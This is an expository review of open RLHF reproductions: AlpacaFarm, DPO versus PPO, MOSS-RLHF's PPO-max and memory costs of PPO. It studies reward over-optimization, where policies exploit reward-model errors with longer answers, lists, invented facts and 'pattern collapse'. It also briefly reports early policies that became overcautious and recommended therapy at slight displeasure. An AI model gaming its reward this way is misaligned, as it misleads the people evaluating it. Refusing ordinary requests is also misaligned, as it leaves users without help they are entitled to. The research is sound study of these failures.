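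The ranking of these weaker methods is somewhat uncertain. The team gave each method at least three tuning runs and acknowledged that more careful tuning might change how PPO compared with expert iteration and Quark.

Simulated and human results put the models in nearly the same order. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98, but this includes models that the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and plain LLaMA, which are easy to tell apart. Among the six models that it trained and tested both ways, the correlation was 0.94. The only difference in order was between the two SFT models, where the one with more examples ranked higher in simulation but lower with people.

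### DPO's tie with PPO

FeedME and reward conditioning both failed to beat the SFT model, which led Dubois and colleagues to suggest that a separate reward model might be important. DPO weakens that suggestion because it learns directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and still matched PPO in simulation. The two failures may have had more to do with how those methods used the pairs. FeedME, for instance, doesn't train on the rejected answers.

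DPO reached 46.8% after one pass over the preference pairs, with a β of 0.1. Training took less than three hours on four A100 GPUs, or under 12 GPU-hours. The best PPO run took at most 16 GPU-hours, plus about 8 for the reward model. DPO therefore saved only a modest amount of compute at this scale, but it has far fewer parts that can go wrong.

Nobody tested AlpacaFarm's DPO model on people or trained it on the human labels. The tie is evidence that noisy simulated annotators rate the two methods equally well. It may not hold for people, because the best PPO model from the simulator gained about ten points with simulated judges and none with human ones.

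### The changes that made PPO work

In their slides, Dubois and colleagues cite the difficulty of getting reinforcement learning to work as one reason so few validated open implementations existed. The team based its version on *lm-human-preferences*, the code OpenAI released in 2019, and made two changes to the algorithm.

The first change was to normalize advantages over all the rollouts of a PPO step. PPO programs usually normalize advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Existing programs tended to do this separately within each minibatch, the small group of rollouts used for one update. Dubois and colleagues found that this made training unstable when minibatches were small.

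The usual approach can go wrong. Suppose four answers each have a single advantage, with A and B in one minibatch and C and D in another.

| Answer | Raw advantage | Normalized over all four | Normalized within its minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.95 | −1.00 |
| C | −1.8 | −0.95 | 1.00 |
| D | −2.0 | −1.05 | −1.00 |

B is a good answer, but PPO makes it less likely because it shares a minibatch with a slightly better one. PPO also makes C more likely, even though C is a bad answer, because it shares a minibatch with a worse one. Larger minibatches usually contain a mixture of good and bad answers, which makes such reversals rarer. Researchers with little GPU memory often have to use small minibatches, so this detail probably hurt the groups with the smallest budgets most.

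The second change was to initialize the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. In preliminary experiments, this worked much better for raising the reward than initializing it from the SFT model. The SFT model has not been trained to judge answers, so a value model that starts from it makes early predictions that are close to guesses.

The remaining settings were these:

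| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per PPO step | 512 |
| Passes over each batch of rollouts | 2, in minibatches of 256 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001, falling to zero over the run |
| Limit on the size of the gradient | 1 |
| γ and λ | 1 and 1 |
| β with human labels | 0.02, fixed |
| β with simulated labels | 0.002, fixed |
| Planned length | 390 steps, or ten passes over the prompts |

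Setting λ to 1 gives noisier advantages than the 0.95 that Stiennon and colleagues used, but it relies less on the value model. This makes it a cautious choice for chat answers of up to 300 tokens.

Flipped labels help explain the tenfold difference in β. The KL penalty competes with the reward model's scores, so the right β depends on how widely those scores vary, and flipped labels compress them. If every annotator prefers answer A to answer B and the labels are clean, the reward model can always reduce its loss by moving the two scores further apart. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1.

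The score ranges in the team's plots fit this account. Average reward runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 with human labels, from about −0.25 to 0.5 with noisy simulated labels, and from about 1.5 to 3.5 with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. But the human range is only slightly wider than the noisy simulated one, so scale alone can't explain a factor of ten. Dubois and colleagues noted that a suitable β also depends on when training stops, and warned that settings found in simulation may not suit human data. This limits the simulator's value for PPO in particular, because PPO is very sensitive to its settings.

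Quality peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 planned steps, or roughly 20,000 to 41,000 rollouts. This took less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs (under 16 GPU-hours), while StackLLaMA's final run used 480 GPU-hours. Finishing the run would have taken several more hours and made the model worse, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

### Why a consistent annotator hid over-optimization

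To study this decline, the team trained separate reward models on labels from crowdworkers, the noisy pool and the single GPT-4 prompt, then optimized against each one to increasing degrees. With the human labels, for example, it tested PPO after 40, 80 and 200 steps, and best-of-n and expert iteration with n set to 4, 16 and 128. To measure win rates, it used human judges for the human labels, the pool without flipped labels for the noisy pool, and the same GPT-4 prompt for that prompt's labels.

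With human labels, the win rates of PPO and best-of-n rose with the reward and then fell, the usual pattern of reward over-optimization. Expert iteration levelled off without falling, perhaps because it never pushed the reward high enough. The noisy pool reproduced these patterns. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 was well ahead of PPO. A researcher who relied on that annotator would have chosen the wrong method and trained for much too long.

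Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. An annotator that applies the same standard every time is easy for a reward model to imitate, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. Crowdworkers disagree with one another, so a reward model trained on their labels predicts their preferences less accurately.

The team also used best-of-n sampling to test the simulator's two sources of variation, multiple annotators and random label flips, separately. When it used all 13 annotators without flipping any labels, win rates kept rising as n grew. When it used only the GPT-4 prompt but flipped 25% of its labels, over-optimization appeared. Random label noise therefore caused most of the over-optimization.

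Random flips have this effect even though they favor no particular kind of answer. With unlimited data they would average out and the reward model would still rank answers correctly, but with 10,000 pairs they don't average out completely. Some feature unrelated to quality will happen to appear more often in the answers labeled as winners, and the reward model will learn to reward it slightly. This error hardly matters when the model scores ordinary answers, but PPO searches for answers with high scores and will amplify it. On this account, more labels or more careful labelers should postpone the decline, but outside groups lacked both.

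The simulator matches human data on over-optimization because the team tuned it to do so, which means the match gives the simulator less independent support than it may seem to. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced over-optimization. The finding that more noise brings more over-optimization doesn't depend on that choice.

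Later researchers reused the noisy setup. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used AlpacaFarm's data splits and flipped 25% of the labels to study whether combining several reward models helps. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used the same rate to resemble real-world data more closely. In that study, an ensemble prevented over-optimization only when each member had trained for at least three passes over the data, whereas OpenAI had stopped after one to keep its single reward model from overfitting.

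### Simulated training, human judges

AlpacaFarm was meant to help researchers choose a method cheaply and then train with human labels. It also tested whether they could skip the human labels, by showing people answers from PPO models trained on simulated preferences.

| Model | Source of preference labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Crowdworkers | 51% |
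| PPO | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT model | None | 44% |
| PPO | Noisy pool of 13 | 43% |

PPO trained on the noisy labels produced no improvement that people could detect. It gained six points with GPT-4's cleaner labels and eleven with human labels. GPT-4's labels were misleading for comparing methods but better for training a model, because the noise that made the other simulator realistic also damaged the reward model. A group that downloaded the noisy simulated preferences, trained with PPO and asked people to judge the result could easily have concluded that PPO didn't work.

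### How much of the gain was length

The PPO models wrote much longer answers than the SFT model. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. The PPO model wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each. Some of the extra text was wrong. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model credited the German people. The PPO model trained on human labels gave a short history of the city that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck its mayor. The one trained on simulated labels added invented early tribes and a Roman town called "Berlinium".

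The models trained on human labels had these average lengths:

| Model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 278 |
| Expert iteration, n = 16 | 458 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 |

One version of the paper gives the average length of PPO's answers as 637 tokens, but the unit must be characters, because the team capped answers at 300 tokens.

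Human labelers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Humans also preferred answers with lists 69% of the time. A policy could have won many comparisons by giving longer answers with lists. Dubois and colleagues said they did not know how much of the improvement came from style and how much from factual accuracy or correctness.

In the paper's most surprising result, human judges gave PPO a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%, probably because PPO's answers were longer. The team had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they averaged 333, about half the length of PPO's. Without that limit, and with GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003, while the PPO model won 44%.

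On *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm's evaluation, always choosing the longer answer matches the human majority 62.2% of the time, almost as often as a single human labeler does (65.7%). The same rule is much worse at ranking models, with a rank correlation of 0.27 with human results, although this figure is based on only nine models. Under the benchmark's GPT-4 judge, the human-feedback PPO model had a win rate of 41.2%, compared with 26.5% for Alpaca 7B, the SFT model trained on all 52,000 examples. PPO therefore kept its advantage under a different judge, but that judge also favored longer answers.

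The team had not corrected for length because people also preferred longer answers. This choice became harder to defend once developers began competing on the benchmark. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the corrected ranking.

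AlpacaFarm's tables allow a rougher check of the effect of length. Best-of-128 answers averaged 680 characters and answers from PPO after 40 steps averaged 683, and both methods used a reward model trained on human labels. With human judges, no best-of-n setting had a win rate above about 51%, while PPO reached 55%. Length may well explain much of both methods' gains over the SFT model, but it doesn't explain PPO's lead over best-of-n.

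## MOSS-RLHF: diagnosing collapse and stabilizing PPO

In AlpacaFarm, PPO's answers eventually got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising. The team discovered this by paying people to compare answers, which most outside groups could not afford to do throughout a training run. Those groups needed warning signs in the run's own metrics, and settings that let PPO train longer without going wrong. In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance offered both. They tried the best-known PPO tricks on 7-billion-parameter models and combined the useful ones into a recipe called PPO-max. Their main conclusion was that policy constraints, meaning limits on how far the policy can move, are the key to making PPO work.

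The group published its code and some of its models in the repository *MOSS-RLHF* (2023). Between 12 and 14 July it released a Chinese reward model and, for English, the SFT model, reward model and final policy. It held back the Chinese SFT model. Most of the PPO tests started from a Chinese SFT model, so outsiders could run the code but not repeat those tests exactly. A workshop version of the paper, *Delve into PPO*, appeared at NeurIPS 2023, where it won a best paper award.

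### Reward models in two languages

For English, the group trained a reward model from LLaMA 7B on 160,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For Chinese, it started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA 7B further pretrained on Chinese text, and hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs, about 31,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. It used 30,000 of the Chinese pairs for training and kept the rest for testing and validation. In addition to using the usual ranking loss, it trained both reward models to predict the text of the preferred answer.

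The Chinese reward model was more accurate than the English one, although it was trained on less than a fifth as much data. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that one answer was clearly better in most Chinese pairs, while many English pairs contained two answers of similar quality. Accuracy therefore depends partly on how hard the test pairs are, which makes figures from different datasets difficult to compare.

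The group also read the test pairs on which the reward models' scores conflicted most strongly with human preferences. In the Chinese examples, the model gave higher scores to much longer answers, some of which contained invented facts. One answer about the gymnast Zou Kai gave the wrong birth year and home province but scored far higher than a shorter, correct one. The English model gave lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. A reply that confidently described kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a kind of porridge scored higher than one that asked the user for more details. Training a policy on these scores rewards long answers and penalizes admissions of ignorance.

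### Why 200 steps of reward training were not enough

Both reward models trained for 1,000 steps, slightly more than one pass over the data. Accuracy improved quickly for the first 200 steps and then so slowly that the 200-step models were about as accurate as the finished ones. But when Zheng and colleagues started PPO from a 200-step reward model, the results were unsatisfactory, and they concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

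They did not explain the difference, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later offered a possible explanation. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but PPO also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one. One reward model scores them 0.1 and 0, and another scores them 2 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, so they are equally accurate, but the variance of the reward is 0.0025 with the first model and 1 with the second.

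Razin and colleagues proved that low variance makes the objective nearly flat, so training improves the policy very slowly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, the bound is about seven times as long for the first reward model. The theorem implies that, under a simplified model of the policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

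This fits the 200-step result, since the ranking loss keeps pushing scores apart after it has put them in the right order. But normalizing the rewards, as PPO-max does, easily removes a difference in scale. For this explanation to hold, the early reward model would also have to separate answers poorly relative to the overall spread of its scores. Another possible explanation is that a test on stored pairs may not show how well a reward model ranks the policy's own answers, as Razin and colleagues also pointed out. The Fudan group also used the reward model to initialize the value model, so an undertrained reward model could have harmed PPO through both the rewards and the value estimates.

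### Pattern collapse

For the PPO tests, the group fine-tuned OpenChineseLLaMA on a million instruction examples and used the result as both the policy and the reference model. The prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. Each machine had eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of AlpacaFarm's peak rate.

Zheng and colleagues first ran vanilla PPO, without the extra safeguards. The average reward rose and the training losses stabilized, as in a healthy run. But human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers better, and the policy eventually did worse against the SFT model even as its reward went up. It had learned a few patterns that earned unusually high scores and used them regardless of the question. The group called this "pattern collapse." It is a form of reward over-optimization, and StackLLaMA's pages of backticks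 were an extreme case.

The collapse wasn't visible in the losses because neither measures the quality of the responses. The value model's loss measures how well it predicts rewards, which are probably easier to predict when the policy always answers in the same way. The policy's loss depends on advantages, which come from the reward model that the policy is exploiting.

The average reward also doesn't show how gains are spread across answers. It rises by 0.5 points whether 100 answers each gain 0.5 or ten gain 5 and the other 90 don't change. Zheng and colleagues therefore plotted the whole distribution of scores on held-out prompts. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse. They argued that prompts differ in how much reward a good answer can earn, so the best policy should appear before the tail does.

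### What KL, length and perplexity reveal

The group compared good and bad runs to find measurements that changed when the reward diverged from human judgment. It settled on three, all based on the policy's behavior rather than the reward model's scores.

| Measurement | What it captures | Change during collapse |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | How unusual the policy's answers would be for the SFT model | Rises |
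| Answer length | How much the policy writes | Rises |
| Perplexity | How uncertain the policy is about its own next token | Falls |

A high KL is a warning because the reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data. Length matters because the reward model was known to favor long answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an answer. If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.9 it is about 1.1. A policy that repeats a fixed pattern gives each next token a high probability, so its perplexity drops. All three metrics take little extra compute to record during training because PPO already generates the answers and computes their token probabilities.

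None of these metrics has a fixed danger level. Early in training, the length and perplexity of answers changed in much the same way under every method tested, including those that stayed stable, so a sudden change is more informative than a gradual one. Zheng and colleagues suspected that a bias in the reward model caused the shared early changes. The KL also has to rise somewhat for the policy to learn. In Anthropic's experiments, Bai and colleagues had found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. They reasoned that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size but changes the KL in proportion to the square of its size, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the KL. The Fudan group found only a weak relation in its smaller models, so researchers can't always use it to judge whether a policy has moved too far for the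 reward it has gained.

Researchers can use these measurements to detect a serious failure, but not to tell which of two similar policies is better, which the group found hard to do with any method. Recording them has since become routine. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the KL from the reference model and the policy's entropy, another measure of its uncertainty, among the values the PPO trainer logs alongside the reward.

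### Limiting the rewards

With these measurements, the group could test each trick by watching whether a run drifted towards collapse. It ran most of the tests on a random subset of its Chinese data and stopped them once the curves were clear enough to compare. The tests therefore show which settings kept training stable, but are much weaker evidence of which settings produced the best model.

The Fudan tests began with reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running standard deviation so that widely spread scores don't cause huge updates. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) had identified it as one of several small additions in standard PPO code, and concluded that many such additions were necessary for PPO's claimed performance. In the Fudan tests, training went the same way with scaling as without it. This is plausible, since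 dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change how far an answer that exploits the reward model scores above ordinary answers, relative to the spread.

Reward normalization and clipping does change that. It subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and cuts off anything beyond a limit δ:

new reward = clip((reward − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

Suppose the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. An ordinary good answer that scores 1.3 has a normalized reward of 0.6, while an exploit that scores 3.0 has a normalized reward of 4.0, nearly seven times as much. If δ is 0.3, both rewards are clipped to 0.3, so the exploit has no advantage over the good answer.

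A limit of 0.3 kept training stable for a while, but the KL and the other measurements crept upward, which suggested to Zheng and colleagues that the run would collapse later. Clipping caps the reward for an exploit, but that reward is still higher than the reward for a below-average answer, so the policy keeps moving towards the exploit. A tight limit also discards much of the information in the scores. If they follow a bell curve, about three quarters of them lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, so clipping reduces most rewards to a label for above or below average. Looser limits led to larger changes in the policy and higher final rewards, though not necessarily to answers that people preferred. The group recommended combining a loose limit with another constraint on the policy.

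Normalizing and clipping the advantages had much the same effect as clipping the rewards, but the clipping limit was harder to choose. The group did this within each minibatch, the practice that had made AlpacaFarm's training unstable when minibatches were small. The group recommended controlling the rewards instead.

It also warned against using too many of these tricks together. For instance, changes to the advantages interfered with clipping of the value model's loss. The two combinations that converged were reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalization and clipping of only the rewards and advantages. A researcher who used every well-regarded trick could easily get a less stable run than one who used only a few.

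### Limiting the policy

The KL penalty produced the clearest improvement. In all the earlier tests, the measurements kept drifting throughout training. With a β of 0.05, the policy corrected itself later in the run and stayed close to the SFT model. Each increase in the penalty kept it closer and reduced the reward it earned. Zheng and colleagues noted that the answers could improve considerably while the KL stayed near zero.

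At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues used a β of only 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward. At a β of 0.05, a KL of 100 would take off 5 points. Both findings may be right for the models concerned. Anthropic had reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and replaced them as new labels came in. It also found that small policies were generally harder to stabilize, probably because their answers differed most from the 52-billion-parameter models' answers in its preference data. Outside groups worked mostly with small policies and fixed data, so they needed the penalty more.

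Other groups' results support the Fudan conclusion, including those of Singhal and colleagues with StackLLaMA's recipe. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to PPO, includes a set of PPO runs that differ only in β. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.77 at a β of 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. Reducing β below 0.2 lowered the reward, although a looser penalty should let the policy collect more, as it did in the Fudan tests. *SuperHF* attributes this to unstable training. The best β was also four times the Fudan value, so here too the setting did not transfer between projects.

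Part of the evidence is circular, however. A KL penalty lowers the KL by design, so a low KL in a run with the penalty does not by itself show that the policy is better. Length and perplexity are more independent checks. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also identifies a theoretical gap in the penalty, which does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few answers have enormously inflated scores. For example, the SFT model might write a certain answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model might wrongly score it at 1,000. If the policy writes that answer 1% of the time, its KL rises by only about 0.15. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.01 points, while the average reward rises by about 10. Clipping the rewards closes this gap because no answer can then score 1,000, which is a good reason to use both clipping and the penalty.

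PPO's own safeguard, clipping changes in probability, didn't stabilize training the way the KL penalty did. Changing the clipping limit, ε, had little effect.

The group also tested importance sampling, in which PPO uses the ratio ρ to correct for rollouts from a slightly older policy. If that policy is much older, the advantage estimates can become misleading. The group tried an extreme case in which the reference model always took the place of the older policy. Training suffered less than expected and fluctuated only in its later stages. Combining this setup with the KL penalty made training even steadier but produced a worse final policy.

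An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many possible tokens, which should discourage it from repeating a pattern. It needs no reference model, and it was the only other method that kept training stable for long. But the policy can raise its entropy by writing at random, so the bonus needs a cap, and changing that cap by just 10% made training collapse. Since the bonus had no clear advantage over the KL penalty even when it worked, the group advised against it.

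Developers of reasoning models have since dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for long chains of reasoning, lets the policy move far from its starting point. It checks final answers with a fixed rule, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. PPO can also work without the penalty in some RLHF setups that use LoRA. The penalty seems to matter most when the reward model is unreliable and the policy can change a lot, as in the Fudan experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives reward with a KL penalty as the typical objective for RLHF.

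### Starting the policy and the value model

When the group skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly to a pretrained model, the model lost much of its ability to produce normal language. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes occasionally, so it has little to reinforce in a model that rarely answers questions.

The value model's starting point mattered less. Training converged to similar results whether the value model began as a copy of the reward model or of the SFT model, and only its early stability differed. Starting from the reward model had worked clearly better in AlpacaFarm's preliminary experiments, but those measured how well PPO raised the reward, and the two groups used very different learning rates and data. The Fudan group got the steadiest training by first freezing the policy and training only the value model until its prediction error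 was close to zero. PPO then started with useful advantage estimates, and the group recommended this pretraining in place of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

The practice is useful because a reward model and a value model serve different purposes, even though both output a score. A reward model is trained to score finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores because they are incomplete. A value model should instead predict the final reward, so its score may be high from the start. In this invented example, a three-part answer receives a final reward of 1.0, exactly what a good value model would have predicted.

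| Part of the answer | Untrained value model's prediction before it | Correct prediction | Advantage with the untrained model (λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The answer was no better than expected, so every advantage should be zero. Instead, the untrained value model's predictions rise as the answer nears completion. Each rise counts as a better-than-expected result, and the earliest tokens get the most credit.

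This was a modest problem in chat answers, but it became serious once researchers used PPO to train models on long chains of reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that the bias towards early tokens made answers shorter and ruined performance. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With standard PPO and a value model copied from a reward model, it solved 5.6% of the test problems. Training the value model beforehand raised this to 29.4%, and also using λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy raised it to 41.9%. Training the value model beforehand for too long can hurt, though. In a separate test, 100 steps gave better results than 150. Yuan and colleagues cite the Fudan paper as an example of starting from a reward model, although that paper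 had also recommended training the value model first.

The other two settings tested made less difference. Different limits on the overall size of the gradient gave results that were hard to tell apart. A λ of 0 made training numerically unstable and a λ of 1 gave noisy estimates, so the group followed earlier practice and used 0.9, which relies on the value model even more than OpenAI's 0.95.

### The PPO-max recipe

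PPO-max combines the methods that did best in these tests. As a procedure, it runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers, then copy it to make the policy and the reference model.
2. Train a reward model and copy it to make the value model. With the policy frozen, train the value model until it predicts rewards accurately.
3. Sample a batch of answers from the policy. Keep only a small store of them, so that PPO always learns from recent answers.
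4. Score each answer, normalize the score with the mean and variance of past scores, and clip it.
5. Subtract the KL penalty at each token.
6. Calculate the advantages and update the policy with the usual PPO objective. Add a loss for predicting ordinary pretraining text, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.
7. Update the value model with a clipped loss, and limit the overall size of the gradients.
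8. Record KL, answer length and perplexity, and read samples or ask judges to compare them if any of the three changes suddenly.

The last step comes from the group's advice on monitoring and is not part of the algorithm. Step 5 comes after step 4 because clipping the total could cut off part of the KL penalty just when the policy had moved furthest. Normalizing the scores first also puts them on a standard scale, which should make a value of β easier to reuse with another reward model.

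The group ran PPO-max for 10,000 steps and reported stable training throughout. Vanilla PPO had collapsed on the same kind of task, so this is good evidence that PPO-max prevents collapse. It is weaker evidence that 10,000 steps are necessary, since AlpacaFarm's policy peaked within 80 steps, although with larger batches.

### Results against the SFT model and ChatGPT

The group then asked annotators to compare answers from the PPO-max models and the SFT models, using prompts that it had kept out of training. The English results were:

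| Prompts | Preferred PPO-max | Preferred SFT | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

If a tie counts as half a win for each side, PPO-max won 78.5% of the harmlessness comparisons and 57% of the helpfulness ones. The Chinese model also improved on both. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar to those of the human evaluators, with more ties on the English harmlessness prompts and larger gains on helpfulness.

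The published examples show the harmlessness gain clearly. When a user asked for a scam that would work on old people, the SFT model outlined a fake charity scheme in six steps, while the PPO-max model refused and explained why. But Bai and colleagues had observed that harmlessness is easier to achieve than helpfulness, because a model can score very well on hostile prompts by learning to recognize and decline them. Some of their early policies became overcautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The PPO-max model probably didn't fail this severely, since it beat the SFT model on helpfulness in the Fudan evaluation, and a model that refused ordinary requests would not have done so.

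The smaller gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret. In several of the examples, the PPO-max answer is a long numbered list where the SFT model wrote a paragraph. AlpacaFarm's data showed that people tend to prefer longer answers and lists, and the Fudan reward models also scored them higher. The group compared PPO-max only with SFT models and ChatGPT. It did not report best-of-n sampling with the same reward model, so we can't tell how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

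The group compared its models with ChatGPT using only the harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as the only judge. Against a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the English SFT model lost 45% of comparisons and the PPO-max model lost 24%. In Chinese, the losses fell from 37% to 29%. The paper's introduction describes this performance as "comparable" to ChatGPT's, but the results section states that the models still lag behind it. Fewer losses also don't necessarily mean more wins, since the models could have tied more often.

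PPO training also lowered the model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Mixing pretraining text into the updates recovered part of the drop. The description of PPO-max includes this text, but the C-Eval comparison lists PPO-max and the version with pretraining text as separate models. Anyone repeating the work would have to find out from the code which version produced the other results.

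Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and had not examined how the results change with model or dataset size, although their introduction mentions tests at 13 billion. They also acknowledged that they had put stability ahead of final performance, and that a stable run does not guarantee a better model. The case for policy constraints is therefore strongest as an explanation of why small models collapsed under an imperfect reward model. It doesn't establish that a constrained policy is the best one available from the same data, and a strict enough penalty would keep any policy stable by preventing it from learning.

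The group considered its preference data too limited in quality and quantity to evaluate the reward models thoroughly. PPO-max can keep a policy from over-exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but it can't correct them. An answer that confidently calls kleicha a porridge would still score higher than an honest request for details. The group took up that problem in its second report, on reward modeling, in January 2024.

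## Memory and compute: trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and low-rank PPO

The Fudan group tested PPO-max on machines with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer wrote in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) that such a machine cost around $200,000 to buy and was nearly impossible to rent because supply was limited. The three worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and had no access to one. Groups like theirs had to make PPO fit on smaller hardware before they could work on its stability.

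### What PPO holds in memory

In the usual mixed-precision setup, most calculations use 16-bit numbers and the Adam optimizer stores its data in 32 bits. Each parameter in training then needs 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that Adam maintains. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB when it is being trained and 14 GB when it is frozen.

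| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 112 GB | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | 112 GB | 14 GB (reference) | 126 GB |
| PPO | 224 GB (policy, value) | 28 GB (reference, reward) | 252 GB |
| PPO with LoRA | Under 1 GB of added matrices | 56 GB (all four) | About 56 GB |

Excluding activations, PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and at least four 80 GB GPUs. Activations are the intermediate results that a GPU stores to compute gradients, and the memory they take grows with the length and number of the answers.

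In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) measured LoRA-based PPO on LLaMA 7B at 53 GB per GPU for the models alone, close to the 56 GB in the table. Full PPO did not fit on their eight A100s, so they estimated its memory use by scaling up from a smaller model. The estimate was 220 GB per GPU, including 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations. This figure is so high because their software divided only the optimizer's records among the GPUs, while each GPU kept full copies of all four models. The team put PPO's total memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. The table's ratio of 2.25 is lower because it leaves out activations and assumes that nothing has to be duplicated.

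### Why generating answers takes most of the time

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read every weight from its memory. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds, and an answer of 256 tokens takes at least 1.8 seconds. The arithmetic for one token would take less than 0.05 milliseconds at full speed, so the processor is idle almost the whole time. During training, the finished answer already exists, so the GPU can process all the tokens together and read the weights only a few times.

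Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) estimated in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that generation accounts for about 20% of the computation in their PPO stage, but generation took most of the time when they timed a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In the LoRA run that Santacroce and colleagues measured, inference took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds spent on each sample.

Generating many answers at once is faster, because each read of the weights can be used for all of them. But each answer in progress needs memory, about 0.27 GB for a 512-token sequence with LLaMA 7B, and PPO's models already fill the GPUs. The shortage therefore makes PPO slow as well as hard to fit in memory.

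### trlX and the models trained with it

CarperAI's trlX library dealt with both problems. It used separate batch sizes for generation and training, so users could generate in large batches even when training needed small ones. To save memory, it offered LoRA and Hydra, an arrangement in which the models share their frozen lower layers. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* describes a summarization run on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. PPO changed only the top 8 layers, so the reference model needed its own copy of only those 8.

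In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a model they could freeze while training it to write text with positive sentiment. They could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward. LoRA worked even at rank 1, where it trained 0.03% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and cut memory use to a third. Sentiment is an easy target, though, and a model may need to change much more to become a better assistant.

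The library's first public reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, appeared in January 2023, before LLaMA. It took GPT-J through all three stages using OpenAI's comparisons. The average reward rose, but the PPO model did worse than the SFT model on ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. OpenAI had seen the same drop, and ROUGE is a poor measure of what people prefer. The tutorial printed samples from both models and left readers to judge them, so it did not show that PPO had helped.

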